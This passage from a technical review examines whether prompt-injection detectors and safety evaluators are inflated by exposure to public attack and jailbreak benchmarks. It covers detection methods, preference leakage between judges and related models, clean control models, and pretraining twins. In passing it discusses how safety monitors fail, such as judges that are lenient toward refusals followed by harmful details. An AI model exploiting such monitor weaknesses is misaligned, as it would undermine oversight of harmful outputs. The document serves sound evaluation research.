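
### Which methods work on a small detector

Most of these methods need a model that generates text or predicts the next token. A fine-tuned DeBERTa detector does neither. It is an encoder that reads the whole prompt at once and outputs only a score for "attack" and a score for "benign". The studies above tested language models, so the last column of the table is based on the access each method needs.

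| Method | Access needed | Can it test a fine-tuned encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | Training corpus | Yes, for whatever training data are available |
| Text completion | Generated text | No |
| Perplexity and Min-K% | Probability of each token in a chosen text | No, though a substitute may work on the backbone |
| Order test | Same | No |
| CDD | Generated text | No |
| CoDeC | Probability of each token in a chosen text | No |
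| Classifier on activations | Model weights and matched unseen items | In principle |

For a backbone like ModernBERT, which learned to fill in missing words, the researcher can hide each word of a prompt in turn and record the probability of the correct one. This gives a rough counterpart to perplexity, but it tests the backbone before fine-tuning, and the developer may not have published that version. The method doesn't work directly on DeBERTaV3, which learned to spot words that another network had replaced. However, DeBERTaV3 doesn't need this test for the six datasets described at the start, because it is older than all of them.

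Exposure in fine-tuning is the more likely problem for these detectors, and the simplest and best way to find it is to search the labelled training data. Such searches revealed the leaked PL-Guard items in the Polish classifier's data and the duplicates in Corll's early test set. When the developer keeps the data secret, a researcher can compare the detector's confidence in the correct label on public items and on closely matched new ones. Unusually high confidence on the public items would be a sign of exposure, but only if the new items are equally easy. A from-scratch detector can help check whether they are.

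Researchers can run more tests on detectors built on language models, such as Llama Guard, if the weights are public. Even then, perplexity may miss exposure in fine-tuning, because training a model to predict only the verdict does little to teach it the wording of the prompt. Researchers should therefore also check the probability of the correct verdict. For a closed model whose provider returns only answers, the choice is mostly between text completion and CDD, the methods that depend most on recitation.

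### Why evaluators have no clean counterpart

A from-scratch model is much less useful as a control for an evaluator. An evaluator has to read a long answer, judge whether it would help someone cause harm, and detect when a polite refusal is followed by the forbidden instructions. A small network can't learn to do this from a few thousand labelled examples.

In the JailbreakBench comparison, Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the pairs, and the string-matching rule agreed with them on 56.0%. If a from-scratch evaluator reached 65%, the 26-point gap wouldn't show whether Llama's score was inflated, or by how much. Adding new pairs wouldn't help much, because an evaluator that is already close to guessing has little room to get worse, so its drop would understate how much harder the new pairs were. Large models with published training data are closer to Llama in skill.

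It also matters whether an evaluator trained on the harmful requests, the answers or the verdicts, because only the verdicts would let it match the experts from memory. Training on the requests could help it recognise a harmful topic, but this helps less when the task is to judge the answer. A newer language model could have trained on the success labels in JailbreakBench's public repository and might reproduce them when a researcher uses it to grade the same responses.

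To test whether an evaluator has seen the public verdicts, experts could recheck them and pick out the clearly wrong ones. An evaluator that repeats those mistakes much more often than others of similar skill has probably seen the verdicts. This test needs no access to the evaluator beyond its answers, but a good benchmark may have too few mistakes for a reliable result.

### When the evaluator is related to the model it grades

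An evaluator can also be biased without having seen any test item. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied evaluators that grade a model trained on the evaluator's own output. The paper calls this a contamination problem, but the bias comes from shared preferences and involves no exposure to the benchmark.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared these "students" on two public tests of general helpfulness.

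The preference leakage score measures how much each evaluator favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is the mean of this 20% and the matching percentage for Gemini and its student. Because both evaluators grade the same answers, a real difference in quality between the students should largely cancel out.

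For the Mistral students, the score averaged 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. A score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair, since two evaluators with the same preferences would also agree.

The bias was smaller when the evaluator and the source of the training data were less closely related:

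| Relation between the evaluator and the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the evaluator's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series | 2.8% |

Style seems to explain much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the meaning, the score between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking an evaluator whether it recognises an answer is not a useful check, because the evaluators could not reliably identify their own students' answers.

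Li and colleagues found that the bias was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger for more subjective ones. They did not test safety evaluators, but judging whether an answer is harmful probably falls somewhere in between. Developers also use large models to write refusals for smaller ones, and an evaluator from the same family might be too lenient towards refusals in its own style, including ones that then give harmful details.

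### Fresh human labels

New expert labels can reveal errors from any of these sources, even in a closed evaluator. In a further experiment on general preferences, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human judgments. GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its own output more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents, by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points, while changing the instructions slightly increased it.

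To check whether an evaluator's agreement with published labels is inflated, researchers could have experts label new prompt-response pairs and compare the evaluator's agreement on the old and new pairs. With 300 pairs in each set and 90.7% agreement on the old ones, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 8 points. Detecting a 5-point drop with the same probability would require more than 3,000 new pairs, because the small number of old pairs limits the precision. The new pairs would also have to be as difficult as the old ones.

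It is cheaper to measure the evaluator's errors on the answers it is currently grading, and then correct the result. Suppose it marks 30% of a model's answers as harmful. Experts check a sample and find that it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%

If the experts labelled 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, the uncertainty in the two error rates alone gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points. This correction doesn't require knowing what was in the evaluator's training data. But the experts should label a separate sample for each model under test, because an evaluator that favours models related to it will have different error rates on different models.

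## Pretrained models with a known training history as controls

A network trained from scratch is too weak a control for an evaluator, and comparing it with a pretrained detector can't separate the effect of language ability from that of exposure to the benchmark. A pretrained model that has never seen the benchmark would be a closer match. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, added such a model to an audit that seemed to have found contamination. The control model showed the same signs of contamination as the suspected models, so they withdrew the finding.

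### A clean model that overturned a finding

The audit covered four models that answer questions about images, including CheXagent, which specialises in chest X-rays. One of the tests was SLAKE-En, which has 1,061 questions about medical scans. For each question, Xu and colleagues calculated a variant of the Min-K% score, which is higher when a model assigns a high probability to even the least likely tokens of the correct answer. They then subtracted the median score of the other three models from each model's score. If the difference exceeded 100 on more than 5% of the questions, they treated the model as suspect.

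CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision exceeded 100 on about 24% of the questions, and the other two models never did. The same 25 questions had the highest scores for both suspect models, although chance would produce an overlap of less than one question. Xu and colleagues first took this as evidence that the two had trained on the same data. They then added BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions.

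| Model | Questions above 100, original four models | Questions above 100, with BLIP-2 added | Largest difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 24.13% | 19.23% | 3,398 and 1,697 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.22% | 19.60% | 3,403 and 1,704 |
| BLIP-2 | | 19.79% | 1,703 |

BLIP-2 exceeded the threshold as often as the suspects, and its top 25 questions were the same as theirs.

The explanation is that the models' scores are on different scales. Xu and colleagues describe a model's score on a question as

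score = g × e + b + noise + effect of exposure

where e is how easy the question is for any model, g is how strongly this model's scores respond to easiness, and b is a constant for the model. Suppose that no model has seen the test, that b and the noise are zero, and that an easy question has e = 300. Two models with g = 0.05 score 15, and two with g = 1 score 300. For either high scorer, the other three scores are 15, 15 and 300, so the median is 15 and the difference is 285. This looks like memorisation, but it comes entirely from the choice of models.

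Adding a third high scorer moves the median to halfway between 15 and 300, which halves the difference to 142.5. In the real audit, the largest differences also halved, from about 3,400 to 1,700. CheXagent exceeded the threshold on 61.5% of the questions with closed answers, such as yes or no, and on none of the open ones, which also fits this explanation.

Xu and colleagues also simulated the audit with five hypothetical models and no exposure. The three models with g = 1 exceeded the threshold on 30.7% of the questions. The team chose the spread of easiness to resemble SLAKE-En, so the simulation shows only that differences in scale can produce such a signal. The evidence that they did so in the real audit comes from BLIP-2, and nobody has searched BLIP-2's training data for SLAKE-En, which was already public. But exposure is unlikely to have raised three different models' scores on the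 same questions by almost the same amount. The result shows only that this statistic can't identify exposure in this group of models, so the two suspected models may still have been exposed.

The order test, which checks whether a model prefers a dataset's published order, did better. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, the four original models and a fifth, MedGemma, all preferred the published order, while BLIP-2 did not (p = 1.000). On PathVQA, LLaVA-OneVision preferred the published order (p = 0.0020), but so did BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016), probably because the dataset groups questions by source. A second outside model, InstructBLIP, showed no preference (p = 1.000). If the team had used only InstructBLIP as a control, they would have kept the contamination finding against LLaVA-OneVision. One clean model showing no preference is not enough to confirm contamination, because another clean model may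 show one.

BLIP-2 also helped to separate exposure from inflation. About a fifth of SLAKE-En's images had a very close match in a collection of 1.85 million medical figures. Xu and colleagues inspected the matches and found at most one possible duplicate. The rest showed the same view of different patients. Two of the four original models gave the correct answers slightly higher probability on the matched images, and the other two gave them slightly lower probability. BLIP-2's difference was close to zero.

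### Private items in place of a clean model

A clean model is also useful when researchers compare original questions with paraphrases. Paraphrasing alone produced a gap of roughly 21 points on HellaSwag, which Xiao and Cheng corrected for by subtracting the gap of a Llama-2 base model. But Llama-2 is newer than HellaSwag and the study's other three benchmarks, so it may have been trained on them too. The subtraction measures only contamination beyond any in Llama-2.

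In their CleanScore audit, Opoku and Banahene replaced the clean model with questions that no model could have seen. They wrote 60 mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K and 40 science questions in the style of ARC, a multiple-choice test. The first version of each question resembles a public one, and they rewrote it twice. A difference between a model's scores on the first versions and the rewrites can't come from exposure, so it estimates the effect of rewriting alone. Each model serves as its own control, which avoids the mismatch in scale that made the medical audit's results misleading.

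For OLMo-2-7B on mathematics, the gap was 1.5 ± 4.5 points on the public questions and 1.7 ± 8.1 points on the private ones. Subtracting one from the other gives −0.2 points. CleanScore also allows for a 2-point difference between the two sets that has nothing to do with exposure, and combines the worst cases:

lowest = (1.5 − 4.5) − (1.7 + 8.1) − 2 = −14.8 points

highest = (1.5 + 4.5) − (1.7 − 8.1) + 2 = +14.4 points

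The published interval is a little wider, because Opoku and Banahene use a stricter confidence level for each part.

They tested five models on both benchmarks and found no clear advantage on the public wording in any of the ten cases. This is weak evidence that the models are uncontaminated, because the full procedure detected a simulated 10-point advantage in only 5% of the mathematics audits and 11% of the science audits. With 800 public and 200 private questions, it would have detected that advantage in 58% and 87% of the audits, respectively.

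Treating the private gap as exact would wrongly narrow the interval. SmolLM2 scored 8.8 points lower on the first versions of the 40 private science questions than on the rewrites. Ignoring the uncertainty in that figure would have produced an apparent advantage of 5 to 15 points on the public benchmark.

The method also detects contamination only when rewriting a question removes the advantage of having seen it, and more private questions would not fix this. The ARC rewrites changed the question but kept the answer options. When Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM-2-1.6B on leaked questions with their correct answers, its accuracy rose by 49 points on the original wording and 51 on the rewrites, relative to questions that had not leaked. The audit would have reported a gap of −2 points. A rewritten injection that kept the attacker's key command would have the same problem, because a detector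 that had memorised the command would recognise it in both versions.

### Finding a pretrained model that is clean

A model older than the benchmark is the easiest clean control to find, which is why DeBERTaV3 is useful for the attack datasets. Newer models need more checking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not been fine-tuned into assistants, by letting each one keep writing after it had answered a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its input.

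ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. On OpenBookQA, a science test, ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of the items and DeepSeek reproduced none. The study counted an item only if the whole question and answer matched, so these figures are strong evidence of exposure. They are also lower bounds on exposure, because a model may not reproduce every text it was trained on.

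The study then marked every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The 16.6-point drop is best read as an upper bound on what the recited items added, since ERNIE might have answered some of them correctly without having seen them. ERNIE would be a misleading control on these tests, because its own inflated scores would hide inflation in the suspected model.

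Models with published training data are safer controls because researchers can search the data. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the data for its OLMo models. But a developer's decontamination may not cover the attack datasets. The evaluation suite for the third generation of OLMo base models covers mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and reading, and includes none of the six attack datasets. Removing every test in that suite from the training data could therefore leave AdvBench or the deepset prompts in place. A researcher using one of these models as a control would have to search for the attack datasets separately, including copies and paraphrases.

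### Pretraining two versions of one model

A stronger control is to pretrain two models with the same architecture, amount of text and training procedure, but include the benchmark in only one model's corpus. The researcher then fine-tunes both on the same labelled attacks. If the detector that saw the benchmark in pretraining scores 93% on it and the other scores 90%, the estimated inflation is 3 percentage points.

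This calculation doesn't require fresh items. Both twins are scored on the same test, so its difficulty cancels out, and both have the language ability that a from-scratch detector lacks. Fresh items would still show whether the exposed twin had also become better at recognising new attacks.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep Ignorance* that pretraining matched versions is feasible. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other filter, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones for the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation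 needed to train a model.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topic, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability. Removing a few thousand attack prompts would change the corpus far less than their filter did. But their filter targeted biology, so their models don't include a pair in which one was trained on a given attack dataset and the other wasn't.

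Meta built Llama Guard on a model about the same size as these models, so twins this large could be the basis for evaluators as well as detectors. Detector backbones can be much smaller. The DeBERTa detectors in the GuardNet comparison have 184 million parameters, and pretraining a network of that size on the same amount of text would take roughly one fortieth of the computation.

The simplest way to make the clean twin is to train it on web text collected before 2023, when none of the six attack datasets was public. The exposed twin would train on the same text plus the chosen dataset. But the added prompts could help simply because they are examples of attacks, as Dubey's experiments with unlabelled test texts suggest. A third version should therefore train on the same number of other attacks in place of the benchmark. The difference between the twins would include everything the added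 prompts taught, while the difference between the exposed twin and the third version would isolate the effect of seeing the test items themselves.

Both the amount and the form of the exposure need to be realistic. One twin could be trained on a single copy of each prompt and another on many copies, either without labels or with each label in the next column, as in a dataset file on the web. Otherwise, a researcher might find no inflation from one unlabelled copy and wrongly conclude that a detector whose backbone was trained on hundreds of labelled copies is also unaffected.

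The usual filtering of web text can also change how much benchmark text the model sees. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, found that the classifiers developers use to select high-quality web text tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores. Filtering may therefore increase the share of benchmark text in the corpus. It is unclear whether this holds for attack datasets, since a blunt request or a garbled jailbreak looks less like good writing than an exam question does. Researchers should count the benchmark's copies after filtering instead of assuming that the model saw as many as they added.

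### Adding the benchmark late in training

Twins take less compute to train if they share most of their pretraining. Godey and colleagues trained French-English models in three sizes and released two versions of each that are close to this design. The Pepper version's final training data included the training questions of some benchmarks. The Garlic version was trained from an earlier copy of Pepper, on data that included the benchmarks' test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two versions share the first 3.9 trillion tokens and differ only in the last 100 billion.

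| Parameters | Average score of Pepper | Average score of Garlic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 58.2 | 58.6 | 0.4 points |
| 8 billion | 67.1 | 70.1 | 3.0 points |
| 24 billion | 65.9 | 81.1 | 15.3 points |

The largest model gained by far the most. The three averages cover different sets of benchmarks, so the effect of size is uncertain, but larger models may memorise more. If so, finding no inflation in a pair of small twins would be weak evidence about a detector built on a large language model.

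Garlic also outscored Pepper on CareQA, a set of medical questions that was not in its training data. The 8-billion-parameter Pepper scored 39.4%, and three Garlic versions scored between 54.8% and 56.3%. Scores on three other unseen tests changed by less than 4 points. Exposure to one benchmark can therefore raise scores on new questions too. Comparing scores on public and fresh items would miss that part of the gain, while comparing the twins on the public benchmark would include it.

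Late exposure is an imperfect substitute for exposure during ordinary pretraining. In the more heavily contaminated versions, the model was trained on the test questions several hundred times, far more often than a model is likely to be exposed to a small attack dataset by accident. Even so, Garlic did not memorise the tests completely, which Godey and colleagues attribute to the other text in the training mix.

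Fine-tuning a finished model on the test is even cheaper. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, did this with models that answer questions about images, because they considered repeated pretraining too expensive. They also made new versions of the test questions by changing a detail in the image, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, so that the correct answer changed.

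Training LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the test for one pass, using small adapters, raised its score on the original questions from 37.8% to 52.5%. The contaminated model scored 44.2% on the altered questions. Park and colleagues treat this 8.3-point drop as a sign of contamination, and present the comparison as a method that needs no clean model. But before contamination, LLaVA scored 69.3% on the altered questions, 31.5 points higher than on the original ones. Because the altered questions were much easier, a slightly contaminated model could have shown no drop and been judged clean.

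The formula from the earlier four-score example gives an inflation of 8.3 + 31.5 = 39.8 points, but contamination raised the score on the public test by only 14.7 points. The other 25 points come from the contaminated model's worse performance on the altered questions, apparently because the fine-tuning damaged its ability. Comparing the two models directly on the public test avoids this error. Even the 14.7 points may include the effect of practice with the test's format, so the clean model should have received the same amount of fine-tuning on similar questions from other sources.

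### How many training runs a comparison needs

One pair of twin models isn't enough, because two models pretrained on exactly the same data can behave differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with one billion parameters each. They pretrained models on 25 corpora, using three random seeds per corpus to vary the starting weights and the order of the training text. They then made two safety-trained versions of each pretrained model, using the same examples in a different order.

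They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt. The table shows how closely these rates correlated between two models, corrected for the noise from using only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
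|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, with a different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the corpus nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Most of the disagreement appears when the pretraining run changes, and changing the corpus too adds only a little more. Adding one attack dataset would alter the corpus much less than replacing it. So if an exposed twin caught some attacks that a clean twin missed, researchers would expect much of that difference even if neither twin had seen the benchmark.

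Using the same seed for both twins would barely help. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed and data, models from the repeated runs correlated at only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that corpus. Small numerical differences between runs on GPUs seem to be enough to change the course of training. Changing the pretraining run had at least as large an effect on smaller models, with 150 and 300 million parameters.

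The overall rate of non-refusal also varies, and it matters more than the pattern for estimating inflation. As an estimate of its corpus's average, a single model's average rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. As a result, comparing one model from each of two corpora ranked the corpora in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

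If detectors varied as much as these models, the standard error of the difference between exposed and clean versions would be 3.44 × √(2/n) points, where n is the number of pretraining runs for each version. Using the earlier rule of 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection gives these limits:

| Pretraining runs for each version | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference likely to be detected |
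|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 8 | 1.7 points | 4.8 points |

Detecting 5 points of inflation would therefore take about eight runs with the benchmark and eight without it, before counting the error from a limited number of test items.

Also testing each twin on fresh items could reduce the number of runs needed. A run that produces a weak detector will probably do badly on both sets, so subtracting the fresh score from the public score removes some of the variation between runs. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.8 across runs, about three runs for each version would be enough by the same calculation. But three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, and the subtraction would also remove any benefit of exposure that carried over to the fresh items.

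Chang and colleagues measured refusals by chat models, so the figure of 3.44 points may not hold for detectors. Fine-tuning on the same labelled attacks could make detectors more alike, or the detectors could learn different shortcuts. A researcher could test this with little compute by fine-tuning existing models that differ only in their pretraining seed, such as the ones Chang and colleagues started from, and measuring how much the detectors' scores vary.

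Branching both versions from one partly trained model, as in Gaperon, would remove the variation from the shared part of training. Some variation would remain. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical safety training. The researcher should therefore make several branches of each version, with the added text in a different order each time, and repeat the experiment from more than one starting model.

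For a fixed budget, many small pairs of twin models are better than one large pair. Eight pairs of DeBERTa-sized backbones would take about a fifth as much computation as one pair the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. The Gaperon results are a reason to add a few larger pairs afterwards, because inflation that is undetectable in a small backbone may be substantial in a large one.
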